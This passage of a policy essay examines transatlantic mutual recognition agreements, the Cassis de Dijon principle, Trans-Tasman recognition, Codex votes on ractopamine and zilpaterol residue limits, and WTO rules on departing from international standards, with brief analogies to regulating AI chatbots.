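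*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes how Commission officials negotiated the annexes for Europe, while each American regulator negotiated its own. American trade officials pushed for a deal and could conclude one, but the regulators had to carry it out. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects people at work, were reluctant to accept foreign safety certificates.

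In most sectors, one side proposes a laboratory and the other has 60 days to confirm it or to contest its competence with documented evidence. A joint committee, in which each side has one vote, handles disputes. If it cannot agree within ten days on whether to suspend a laboratory, the laboratory is suspended at the request of the side that complained. No court can order either side to comply. A side that loses market access can ask for consultations, suspend its own obligations or end the agreement.

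| Sector | American regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Federal Communications Commission | In use since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Federal Communications Commission | In use since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | In use from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | OSHA | Never in use; the EU suspended its obligations in 2003 |
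| Medical devices | FDA | Abandoned in 2003 |
| Inspections of medicine factories | FDA | Failed at first; in full use since July 2019 |

### Radios and interference

Electromagnetic compatibility means that a device works without causing electrical interference that disturbs other devices or failing because of interference from them. Laboratories can measure this. Makers of telecommunications equipment already sold to a world market that relied increasingly on international standards. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 laboratories for telecommunications equipment and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility.

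The two sides first had to agree on who would vouch for the laboratories. In the EU, each government approved its own testing bodies and was responsible for them. The United States had no coordinated system, and European officials doubted that American regulators could guarantee the quality of private laboratories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore set up a programme to oversee these laboratories, modelled on the European system. The Federal Communications Commission, which used to certify new telecommunications equipment itself, began letting private laboratories do so in 1998. Once it relied on private laboratories at home, accepting foreign ones was a smaller step.

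The EU tried to link these sectors to electrical safety, where its exporters had more to gain. The annex on electromagnetic compatibility was to start only once the two sides had accepted a representative number of laboratories for electrical safety. The joint committee later amended the transitional arrangements, according to USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*. The electromagnetic compatibility annex went ahead, but the electrical safety annex never did.

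NIST still serves both sectors. American exporters need the annexes less than before because the EU now lets manufacturers declare for themselves that much of this equipment complies.

### Electrical safety

American employers may use many kinds of electrical equipment only if a laboratory that OSHA recognises has certified it. The annex offered European laboratories a way to gain that recognition. A European authority would assess a laboratory under OSHA's procedures and send OSHA the file, and OSHA "shall rely" on that authority for on-site reviews.

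OSHA nevertheless insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and from October 2000 it asked for a fee. It complained that the EU had passed on applications from 15 countries without much review and that most of the applications were not in English. It rejected several as incomplete. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a functioning joint committee could have solved such problems.

On 21 January 2003 the EU suspended its obligations under the annex. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) gives two main reasons. The United States had not followed the agreed procedure for recognising laboratories, and it had not maintained authorities legally able to rely on European on-site reviews. Correia de Brito and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that neither side ever suspended the annex.

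The second reason is a flaw in the agreement. The negotiators promised that OSHA would rely on foreign reviewers, but they left in force the regulations under which OSHA itself recognises laboratories. OSHA agreed only to consider changing them.

European companies also had more commercial interest in the annex than American ones. The EU already let makers of ordinary electrical equipment declare compliance themselves, so American exporters did not need a laboratory. Nicolaidis and Shaffer found no American industry group that pressed OSHA to carry out the annex, and the laboratories OSHA already recognised would only have gained competitors. The EU's suspension therefore put little pressure on the United States.

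The European Commission then asked OSHA to adopt the European system and accept manufacturers' own declarations. OSHA invited comments on the idea in October 2008 (OSHA, 2010) and refused in December 2010. Its head, David Michaels, called the existing system reliable and cost-effective, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system*. In 2023 European manufacturers were still asking for an agreement that would let EU laboratories certify machinery and electrical equipment for the American market. Orgalim (2023), which represents them, said that 37 categories of product needed a mark from a laboratory recognised by OSHA.

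### Medical devices and boats

Under the medical devices annex, private bodies in Europe would have evaluated some devices against American rules, and the FDA would normally have endorsed their reports. TACD, the network of consumer groups, called this unacceptable because it gave a regulator's duties to private organisations in another country. A body that depends on fees from the makers it evaluates has a reason to be lenient. But in 1998 the FDA began a programme that let private bodies test and certify most medical devices, which suggests that it objected less to private testers than to testers that other governments had chosen.

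The two sides planned three years of seminars, joint training and observed inspections to build trust. They extended the work by two years but did not finish, and gave up in 2003. An FDA official said the agency would not compromise its mission of protecting health for the sake of the trade balance, and complained that it had too little money for the extra work. More recently the FDA has explored one-way recognition. In fiscal year 2025 it met European authorities to discuss how they might rely on American authorisations, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA publishes CDRH International Harmonization Annual Assessment fiscal year 2025*.

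The annex on recreational boats covered only safety, so it stopped working when the EU added limits on noise and exhaust emissions. Few American boatbuilders had used it, because they preferred the European testing bodies they already knew. TACD had warned that recognition agreements tie two sets of rules together and make them harder to improve. An agreement on testing chatbots would become outdated sooner, because governments change their AI rules more often than their rules for boats.

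By 2016, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues, the annexes in use covered only about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had expected. The Commission had already decided in 2004 that there was no point in more agreements of this kind with the United States unless the two sides first aligned their rules. That year they did conclude an agreement on 49 types of ship's equipment, for which both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

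### Medicine factories: recognition after two decades

Regulators inspect medicine factories for good manufacturing practice, such as clean equipment and reliable records. Under the 1998 annex, two inspection systems counted as equivalent if each gave enough information to decide whether a factory met the rules, even if their procedures differed. National authorities carry out the EU's inspections, so the FDA had to assess each one separately, considering its legal powers, training, staffing and safeguards against conflicts of interest. The FDA did not finish these assessments in the three years allowed.

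A US law of 2012 gave the FDA clear authority to recognise inspections by foreign regulators that it found capable. In May 2014 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) started again on recognising each other's inspections. EU countries already had their inspectorates audited by inspectors from two other countries, and the EU invited the FDA to watch. The FDA first observed British and Norwegian inspectors auditing Sweden's inspectorate, and by March 2017 it had observed 13 more audits, according to RAPS (2017), an association of regulatory professionals. It could see how good the Swedish inspectors were and how strictly other Europeans judged them.

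The two sides announced a revised annex in March 2017. In June the Commission confirmed that the FDA inspected factories to a standard equivalent to the EU's, and from 1 November European authorities could rely on its results. The FDA began with Austria, Britain, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain and Sweden, according to GaBI Online's *US and EU sign milestone mutual recognition agreement*, and added the other countries as it finished assessing them. Slovakia was the last of the 28, and the arrangement came into full use on 11 July 2019, according to *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019) from Fimea, Finland's medicines regulator.

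The 1998 annex would also have let the FDA start with a partial list of countries, so its wording was not the main obstacle. By 2017 the FDA had a clearer legal basis and had watched European auditors at work.

Regulators say the agreement mainly saves inspectors' time, because they can leave factories in each other's territory to local inspectors and concentrate on riskier sites elsewhere. About 40 per cent of the finished medicines sold in the EU come from overseas, and 80 per cent of the manufacturers of their active ingredients are outside the Union, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017). Companies also benefit because they no longer have to retest in the EU a batch they made and tested in the United States, though a qualified person in the EU must still certify it.

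The FDA and the European authorities accept each other's findings about how a factory works, but they still decide separately whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. In AI, the closest parallel would be for one authority to accept another's audit of a developer's safety procedures but still decide for itself whether the developer's chatbot behaves acceptably.

### Cassis de Dijon

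EU states go further and accept many goods made to different rules. This principle comes from a 1979 ruling on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. The German authorities had told the retailer Rewe that it could not sell the drink, because it contained 15 to 20 per cent alcohol and German law required at least 25 per cent for fruit liqueurs. Germany argued that weak spirits would get people used to alcohol, and that their makers would have an unfair price advantage because alcohol was the most expensive ingredient and carried a high tax.

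The EU's Court of Justice rejected both arguments. Germans could already buy plenty of weaker drinks and often diluted strong ones, and a label could show how much alcohol the liqueur contained. The Court held that if producers lawfully make and sell a drink in one member state, the others must normally let it in.

A state can still refuse a product when it needs to protect an important public interest. The Court named effective tax supervision, public health, fair trading and consumer protection, and later rulings added others, such as the environment. The EU treaties separately allow restrictions on grounds including public morality and public security. The restriction must be necessary, so a state cannot ban a product if a label would solve the problem. A label could tell users that a chatbot is a machine, but it would not stop the chatbot from helping someone build a weapon.

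The ruling matters most for goods without common EU rules. For cars, medicines and many other products that can do serious harm, the EU has written common requirements, and states recognise approvals or tests under them. Governments have resisted applying the principle to services. In 2004 the Commission proposed to let companies offer many services across the EU under their home country's rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe opposition across the political spectrum from people who feared this would disrupt the social order of the country where the service was provided. The EU dropped that rule before it adopted the law in 2006. A chatbot is more like a service than a physical product, so its developer may not get the freedom that Rewe won.

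The principle works for goods because courts can enforce it. A company that meets an unjustified ban can go to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and the Commission can also take the government to the Court. European laboratories had no comparable remedy against OSHA.

### Australia and New Zealand

Under the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement, in force since 1998, goods that can be legally sold in Australia can also be sold in New Zealand, and vice versa, unless the arrangement makes an exception. It goes further than Cassis in that Australia and New Zealand assume their rules protect the public equally well, whereas under EU law this has to be assessed.

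The list of exceptions is long. Customs, tax and intellectual property laws still apply to imports. So do rules on how shops sell goods or how carriers transport them, as long as those rules treat local products the same way. Permanent exemptions cover farm chemicals, risky foods and gaming machines. In 2010 the governments made five more exemptions permanent, for medicines and similar products, hazardous substances, radio devices, gas appliances and road vehicles. The list can also shrink, as it did in 2011 when several more foods came under the arrangement.

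An Australian state, or New Zealand, can also temporarily exempt a product it considers dangerous. Ministers from all the governments then decide whether to set a common standard, and a two-thirds majority binds everyone. But governments often banned consumer products without starting this procedure, which left the bans unenforceable. There were so many of these bans that Australia moved to a single national system for banning consumer products.

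Each government has put the arrangement into its own law. It is not a treaty, because the Australian states are parties to it and cannot sign treaties, and no supranational court has authority over Australia and New Zealand. The arrangement also depends heavily on close political ties. The two countries' first preferential trade agreement dates from 1922, and their citizens have been able to work in either country since the 1970s. New Zealand's ministers sit in the councils where Australian governments coordinate their policies, and can raise objections to Australian rules there.

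A 2009 review by Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, found that regulators applied the arrangement inconsistently and that nobody supervised it properly. The Commission still judged that the arrangement had increased trade in goods.

### The 2025 statement on car standards

On 21 August 2025 the EU and the United States said in a joint trade statement that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. This went well beyond the 1998 agreement, under which each side kept its own requirements, and it covered a product that even Australia and New Zealand had excluded.

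The 1958 vehicle agreement would not prevent the EU from admitting American cars. But manufacturers certify their own cars in the United States, so the EU would be trusting them more than the American government. To admit European cars in return, the United States would have to change its law or its safety standards, which apply to every new car sold there.

Road safety groups, including ETSC, objected that American standards do less to protect people outside the car. The EU has long required pedestrian-protection tests, which NHTSA had only recently proposed. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose by more than half between 2010 and 2022, while road deaths in the EU fell. Road design, speed and the size of the cars people buy also affect these figures, so they do not isolate the effect of vehicle standards. But the objection does not depend on them, because under mutual recognition a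 maker can avoid a requirement that only one side has by choosing the other side's rules.

American rules are stricter on some points. For example, American crash tests include dummies without seat belts, while European tests assume that occupants wear them. Officials could compare the two sets of rules requirement by requirement and recognise only those that protect people equally well. That would take much longer than a general promise, but it would answer most of the objection.

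The statement did not change either side's vehicle law. In July 2026 the two sides were still writing their own rules and moving in opposite directions, according to *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026). The EU had begun to require a camera that watches the driver, while the United States was considering whether driverless cars need a steering wheel. These changes do not contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of car. Under mutual recognition, however, dealers in Europe could sell an American car without the camera beside European cars that must have one.

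## Codex food standards and the vote on ractopamine

The EU and the United States have never agreed to accept each other's rules on drugs that make farm animals grow faster. Instead, they have argued about them in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body. In July 2012 the Commission adopted limits for residues of one such drug, ractopamine, by 69 votes to 67. The EU, China and Russia continued to ban it.

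The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) created Codex in 1963. It had 184 member states plus the EU in 2012, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). Industry and consumer groups attend as observers without a vote. Many states base their food laws on Codex standards, which became more important in trade disputes when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995.

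### Eight steps and a majority vote

A Codex standard normally goes through eight steps. After the Commission approves the work, a first draft goes to governments for comment and then to a specialised committee of officials. At Step 5 the Commission provisionally approves the draft. Governments and the committee review it again, and at Step 8 the Commission decides whether to adopt it. The Commission can skip the second round for texts that few members dispute.

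For residues of animal drugs, the first draft relies on advice from the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). Its scientists estimate how much of a drug a person can safely eat every day and recommend limits for meat. They serve as individuals, and governments then decide whether to turn their advice into a standard. Most of their evaluations draw on manufacturers' unpublished data (FAO 2010), so outsiders cannot easily check them.

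In 1995 the Commission adopted four statements of principle on how far governments may look beyond the science. Standards must rest on sound scientific analysis, but governments may also consider other legitimate factors that bear on consumers' health and fair trade. The fourth statement allows members that agree on the level of health protection but differ on other matters to abstain from accepting a standard without preventing its adoption. European members tried to delete that statement and failed, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session.

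The Commission may vote only after every effort to reach consensus has failed. The chair decides when that has happened, though the Commission can overrule this decision. A simple majority of the votes cast is then enough, and abstentions don't count. The EU casts one vote for each of its member states present.

A member that loses a vote can record its disagreement as a reservation in the meeting report, but the standard does not change. In 1995 members still had to tell Codex whether they accepted each standard and explain any differences, much as states do in aviation. The Commission later abolished that duty.

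### From a human trial to a limit for meat

Farmers add the drug ractopamine to the feed of pigs and cattle in the last weeks before slaughter so that the animals put on more lean meat. It acts on the same receptors as adrenaline, and in people a large enough dose makes the heart beat faster. By 2012 the United States and 25 other countries had approved it, according to AASV, an association of American pig veterinarians.

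JECFA set the safe daily intake of ractopamine in 2004, using a trial in which six healthy men took single doses of between 5 and 40 milligrams. It concluded that the smallest dose had no effect on the heart. For men weighing 75 kilograms on average, 5 milligrams is 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. JECFA divided this by 10 to allow for differences between people, and by a further 5 to allow for sensitive individuals and the small size of the trial. The result was 1.34 micrograms per kilogram, which it rounded down to 1. A person weighing 60 kilograms could therefore eat up to 60 micrograms a day.

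JECFA calculated the limits for meat differently, starting from how much of the drug remains in an animal when the farmer uses it as directed. It then checked whether people who ate such meat would stay below the safe intake. MacNeil and Soback, in *Ractopamine Hydrochloride*, give the figures JECFA used. Twelve hours after the last feed, pig kidneys contained an average of 27.6 micrograms per kilogram, with a standard deviation of 22.1. The experts added three standard deviations, to cover nearly all animals, and multiplied by 0.89 to convert from the salt that farmers use to the drug itself. That gives (27.6 + 3 × 22.1) × 0.89, or about 84, and they recommended a limit of 90. The same method produced a limit of 40 for liver. Muscle and fat contained so little that the experts set the limit at 10, twice the smallest amount that laboratories could reliably measure at the time.

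To check the limits, JECFA used a standard food basket designed to overstate how much meat most people eat. The table assumes that every item contains the maximum permitted amount.

| Food eaten in a day | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Ractopamine itself (micrograms) | Factor for breakdown products | Total residue (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 g muscle | 10 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 100 g liver | 40 | 4.0 | 5 | 20.0 |
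| 50 g kidney | 90 | 4.5 | 6 | 27.0 |
| 50 g fat | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **12.0** | | **50.5** |

Multiplying the limits by the amounts of food gives 12 micrograms, a fifth of the safe intake. But inspectors measure only ractopamine itself, and an animal's body converts much of the drug into other substances. JECFA assumed that these were equally harmful and multiplied the figures for liver and kidney to account for them. The total of 50.5 micrograms matches JECFA's own estimate and is 84 per cent of the safe intake.

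Liver and kidney account for 93 per cent of that total. A person who ate only the muscle and fat would take in 3.5 micrograms, about 6 per cent of the safe intake. In 2006 JECFA repeated the calculation for the whole basket with typical residues instead of the maximum and got 9 micrograms.

### The dispute over six volunteers

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food, accepted that the human trial was the most relevant evidence but concluded it was too weak to support any limit. EFSA's *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009) explains that researchers had designed the trial only to choose doses for a larger one. The men knew they were taking the drug, which could have influenced the results. One dropped out before the highest dose because he felt his heart pounding. All were between 19 and 26, so the trial could not show how the drug affects older people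 or people with heart disease.

EFSA also calculated that such a small trial would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting a 10 per cent change in the amount of blood the heart pumps. The trial would have needed about 60 volunteers to have the usual four in five chance. EFSA therefore could not be sure that a dose of 5 milligrams had no effect.

JECFA's secretariat replied that the experts had considered all the relevant studies, including studies of monkeys that supported the same safe intake. It added that EFSA had only reviewed JECFA's published evaluation and not looked at the original data. That understates EFSA's work, because the manufacturer had given EFSA the original study reports and EFSA ran its own statistical analysis. EFSA also doubted the monkey studies. The monkeys received the drug for weeks or months, and some lost receptors that the drug acts on. Monkeys that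 received it in a single meal might have reacted more strongly.

The criticism of the trial seems sound to me, but how much it matters in practice depends on how far the safe intake would move. EFSA mentioned a more cautious starting point of 35 micrograms per kilogram instead of 67, taken from the lower end of the statistical range for the most sensitive heart measurement. Dividing 35 by 50 gives a safe intake of 42 micrograms for a person weighing 60 kilograms. The worst-case basket would exceed that, but the basket with typical residues would stay well below it. EFSA would not set a limit this way because it thought the choice of safety factor would become arbitrary.

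Even the worst-case basket contains about a hundredth of the smallest dose in the trial. EFSA did not find that meat with these residues was harmful, and it agreed with JECFA that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer.

### The EU ban and the treatment of animals

The EU opposed the limits before it had EFSA's advice. A 1996 EU law had banned the use of ractopamine's class of drugs to make animals grow, along with imports of meat from animals treated with them. In 2007, the EU cited that law as its reason for opposing the limits in the committee on animal drugs. The committee sent the limits to the Codex Commission anyway, because the objection was not scientific. The European Commission then asked EFSA to look for scientific grounds for concern.

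*EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012), a paper from the American Institute in Taiwan, which represents the United States there, argues that this law made it hard for the EU to take part in good faith. The order of events suggests that the EU would have opposed the limits whatever EFSA found. Even so, the small size of the trial, which had only six men, remains a weakness in the evidence for the limits.

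The EU also objected to giving animals drugs solely for growth. Its draft reply to the 2012 vote mentioned ethical concerns about animal health and welfare. There was some basis for those concerns, since the American label for pigs had to warn that treated animals were at higher risk of becoming unable to walk. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* cites a finding that American authorities had received reports of harm to more pigs from ractopamine than from any other animal drug, including trembling, broken limbs and death. The US Food and Drug Administration replied that such reports do not prove that the drug caused the harm.

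The United States told the Commission in 2011 that no government would have to let its own farmers use ractopamine, and that governments would simply be able to import meat knowing it was safe to eat. This answers concerns about consumers' health but not about animals, because if European governments banned only domestic use, their shoppers would still be buying meat from animals treated abroad. A limit on residues cannot settle the disagreement about animals. An expert panel on AI would face the same difficulty with companion chatbots. It could measure how often users become dependent on them, but governments would still have to decide whether companies should sell artificial partners at all.

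### China and the meat of organs

China objected that JECFA had not recommended residue limits for lungs, stomachs and intestines, which many Chinese consumers eat. It submitted studies of its own pigs, in which the lungs held more ractopamine than most other tissues and lost it slowly.

JECFA reviewed these data in 2010 and kept its recommendations. Using the Chinese study with the highest residues, it estimated that the standard basket contained about 31 micrograms, half the safe intake. In its simulation of 80 years of daily meals, the standard basket exceeded the safe intake on fewer than 2 per cent of days. When 250 grams of liver replaced the basket's liver and kidney, the figure rose to between 8 and 9 per cent, and with 200 grams of kidney it passed 50 per cent. When JECFA replaced the liver and kidney with 300 grams of lung, the estimated intake exceeded the safe level in two of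 the three Chinese studies that it analysed in full.

These are extreme diets, and exceeding the safe intake for a day is not in itself harmful, because the intake includes a safety factor of 50. Still, JECFA concluded that governments might need special measures for lungs. Its secretariat was more reassuring at the Commission's 2011 session, saying that the residues in lungs did not indicate a health concern and that people usually eat lung in place of other meat. China said that it could consider the limits once the experts had fully assessed lungs and other organs.

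### From deadlock to three votes

The limits first came before the Commission for final adoption in 2008 and stayed at Step 8 for four years. After the 2010 session failed to reach agreement, the chair gathered a small group to look for a compromise. It included the United States, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU and six other members. The group met several times but did not find one. The EU complained that the process had not always been neutral or transparent, according to the report of the 2011 session, reproduced by the University of Reading (2011).

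At that session, supporters of the limits warned that refusing them would undermine the experts and encourage members to block other standards for non-scientific reasons. China replied that it and the EU together produced 70 per cent of the world's pork and ate more than 70 per cent of it, so a standard without their support would damage Codex's credibility. The United States asked for a vote. Some governments that would have accepted the limits did not want a vote, because they thought members had not yet tried hard enough to agree.

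The Commission therefore voted on whether to hold a vote, and decided against it by 68 to 59, with nine abstentions (Alemanno and Capodieci 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*).

In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote and the EU requested a secret ballot. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), from the US agriculture department, records what followed:

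| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the votes by secret ballot | 92 | 41 |
| Proceed to a vote on adoption | 68 | 64 |
| Adopt the limits | 69 | 67 |

Codex members adopted the limits on ractopamine residues by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. The limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, as JECFA had recommended eight years earlier. The EU and eight other members recorded reservations.

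After the vote, American cattle farmers praised the Commission for trusting science, while Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, said that trade concerns had prevailed over it. The American delegation welcomed the result but said that voting should remain a rare exception.

The adopted limit for muscle was stricter than the American limits, which Food Safety News gives as 30 for beef and 50 for pork. This made little difference to American exporters, because the highest average for muscle in the studies JECFA reviewed was about 5, so meat from animals treated as directed would normally pass. The exporters needed an international limit above zero because it would make a foreign ban easier to challenge.

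### After the vote

The EU, China and Russia kept their bans. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012), a note to EU farm ministers, warned that other countries might use the new standard to question the EU's policy. In October the ministers confirmed the ban and regretted that the standard had passed by only two votes, according to 3tres3 (2012), a pig industry website. A draft of their conclusions also asked the European Commission to make sure that countries where farmers used ractopamine kept a separate, drug-free supply chain for meat bound for the EU.

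Alemanno and Capodieci expected the standard to start another long transatlantic trade dispute. Large exporters mostly adapted instead. Russia stopped imports of American beef and pork over ractopamine in February 2013, months after joining the WTO. That year Smithfield, a large American pork company, moved much of its production to pigs raised without the drug. In 2019 two more of the biggest American meat companies, JBS USA and Tyson, announced they would stop buying pigs raised on it. Swine fever was then killing Chinese pigs, and China needed to import more pork.

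These companies followed the strictest rule for much of what they produced, and the chatbot developer in the opening example could take the same approach to reminders. They could do this because meat from pigs raised without ractopamine meets every country's rule on the drug. The 2012 vote did not open the Chinese or Russian market to treated meat, and the size of those markets mattered more to the companies than the Codex limit.

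Taiwan, by contrast, relaxed its ban, although it is not a member of Codex and had no vote. Its government was already planning to allow residues in American beef before the vote, and six weeks afterwards it announced permitted levels for beef imports and rules for labelling the meat's origin. In 2021 it also admitted pork with residues, and that December voters rejected a proposal to restore the ban. The Codex standard gave the government an international benchmark to cite at home. But Taiwan also wanted closer trade relations with the United States, so the standard alone probably does not explain the change.

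### The hormone vote of 1995

The Commission had already split this way over five growth hormones for cattle, which the EU also banned. At its 1995 session, European members wanted to postpone the decision until after a scientific conference that the European Community planned to hold later that year. Their motion lost by 31 votes to 28, with five abstentions. EU states cast 14 of the 28 votes for postponement. China voted with the United States against it.

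The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community, then only an observer, regretted that members had decided such an important matter in secret. The two sides later switched positions over ractopamine, when the United States asked for an open vote in 2011 and the EU wanted a secret one in 2012. A secret ballot protects small countries from pressure by large trading partners, but it also prevents their citizens from finding out how their governments voted.

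The hormone limits soon became part of a WTO dispute over the EU's ban. Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, argues that the link with trade law changed Codex. Senior food officials had once sought agreement, but with trade disputes now a prospect, they increasingly settled matters by majority vote.

Votes on standards remain rare, however. At its 2023 session the Commission adopted more than 400 pesticide limits by consensus, although the EU recorded reservations about some of them. Using drugs to make animals grow is different because opponents object to the practice itself and do not want to let the standard pass.

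### Zilpaterol: agreement on the science, disagreement on the standard

Zilpaterol is a cattle drug of the same class as ractopamine. In 2012 the EU and others opposed even asking JECFA to evaluate it. They said they would block consensus on any limit, so the work would waste time and money. The United States objected to judging a drug before the experts had studied it. FAO's legal adviser pointed out that Codex had always let drugs that met its criteria go forward for evaluation, and the Commission let zilpaterol go forward too.

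Ten years later, in November 2022, the Commission voted to adopt the limits at Step 5 but voted against changing its rules for that session to let them go straight to Step 8, according to the University of Reading (2022). The session also concluded that JECFA's assessment was a robust basis for the limits, though three members recorded reservations.

The Commission confirmed that conclusion in November 2023, so most opponents were no longer disputing the science. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) describes two attempts at compromise. Britain, which had left the EU, proposed a footnote that members could use to abstain from accepting the standard, in line with the statements of principle. The United States and many others replied that Codex standards were already voluntary and that a footnote would devalue them. The EU offered to let the limits advance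 to Step 8 if the Commission then held them there without adopting them. The United States, Canada, New Zealand and Ecuador opposed this because it would have left the matter unresolved.

The objection to the footnote is not entirely convincing. If a standard were purely voluntary, a note confirming that would do no harm. The United States cared about the footnote because a Codex limit helps exporters challenge a stricter national rule, and the note might have weakened this advantage. For the same reason, the EU would not let the limits pass with only a recorded reservation.

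The Commission could not reach consensus, so it voted 86 to 51 to advance the limits and 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time.

| Vote on adoption | For | Against | Abstentions | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

The EU had 27 member states in both 2012 and 2023. If it cast all 27 votes against each drug, opposition from the rest of the world fell from 40 votes to 22. Agreement on the science may have contributed to the fall, but the table does not show why governments changed their votes. *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Jukes, 2023) quotes the chair on members' impatience to settle the question after more than a decade.

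### Proposals to change the rules

After the ractopamine vote, EU governments considered ways to stop narrow majorities from deciding standards. The Council of the European Union's draft *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) sets out their ideas. Codex could drop work early when members clearly would not agree, or suspend a text at Step 8 until they did. Some governments also wanted to require a large majority for any vote.

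All three standards would have failed under the two-thirds majority that the ICAO Council needs for a new annex on aviation, and under the four-fifths majority that vehicle regulators require. But a higher threshold would also make standards easy to block. With the 137 votes cast on zilpaterol, a four-fifths rule would let 28 votes stop a standard, so the EU's 27 members would need only one ally. When governments in the vehicle forum fail to agree, they can keep their own rules and not recognise anyone else's. A blocked food standard would do more harm to countries that cannot assess a drug themselves, because many of them copy Codex limits into their own laws.

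Suspending a text can also delay a decision for years. When the Commission asked for a new scientific review in 2012, limits for a hormone that makes cows give more milk had been waiting at Step 8 since 1995.

The threshold was still a simple majority in 2023. Members had been drafting guidance on how to apply the statements of principle when they agree on the science but not on the standard. The chair largely followed that draft in the zilpaterol debate, but the debate still ended in two votes. The Commission closed its discussion of the guidance at the same session.

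## How trade law treats a state that departs from an international standard

The EU kept its bans on growth hormones and ractopamine after losing the Codex votes on them. Codex cannot punish a member for that, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) can let other countries raise duties on European goods if a ban breaks trade law. Two WTO treaties, both in force since 1995, set out how far a state may depart from an international standard. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement) covers food safety and animal and plant health. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement) covers technical rules for other products, such as cars and radios.

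The WTO does not write product standards, but its members have promised to use standards written by other bodies. A member that objects to another member's rule can bring a case before a panel of trade experts. Until 2019, either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members gave the final ruling on questions of law.

### Duties and permitted departures

Under Article 3.1 of the SPS Agreement, members must base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist. Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires them to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" their technical regulations, which are compulsory rules for products. The TBT duty also covers standards that are nearly finished.

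A state that adopts an international standard in full gains a legal presumption in its favour. Under Article 3.2 of the SPS Agreement, a panel presumes that the state's rule complies with trade law. The presumption in Article 2.5 of the TBT Agreement is narrower. It covers only rules that pursue an aim listed in the treaty, such as safety, health, environmental protection, national security or the prevention of deception, and a panel presumes only that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A complaining state can rebut either presumption with evidence.

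| What the state does | SPS Agreement | TBT Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the standard in full | The panel presumes that the rule is lawful | The panel presumes that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, if it has a listed aim |
| Builds on the standard without copying it | Allowed, without the presumption | Allowed if the rule contradicts no relevant part of the standard, without the presumption |
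| Departs from the standard | Allowed for a higher level of protection that a risk assessment supports | Allowed if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim |

The TBT Agreement gives climate, geography and technological problems as examples of why a standard might not work. Finland, for instance, could argue that a driving-software standard that covers only dry roads is ineffective on ice.

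Under the TBT Agreement, a state that plans to depart from a standard must also notify other WTO members if its rule may significantly affect their trade. It must do so while the draft can still be changed, allow time for written comments and take them into account. On request, it should point out where the draft deviates from the standard. In an emergency it may act first and notify afterwards. In aviation, by contrast, a state can simply report to ICAO a difference that already exists.

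The duties to recognise other states' rules and tests vary in strength. Article 4 of the SPS Agreement obliges an importing state to accept a different rule as equivalent if the exporting state objectively demonstrates that the rule achieves the importer's level of protection. The exporting state must let the importer's inspectors in to check. Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement asks members only to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those rules meet the aims of their own.

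Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement has a similar condition for tests. Members must accept foreign results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own. This would have been little help to the European laboratories that wanted OSHA's recognition, since OSHA was not satisfied. Article 6.3 only encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements.

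Under the TBT Agreement, an importing state's testing may not be stricter than necessary to give it adequate confidence that a product complies. If a maker changes a product that has already passed, the authority may check only what it needs to be confident that the product still complies. A carmaker that updates its driving software every month could cite this rule against an authority that repeats every test. The authority could reply that a small change to software can alter its behaviour in unrelated situations, so it needs to repeat most of the tests.

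### Hormones: the right to be stricter

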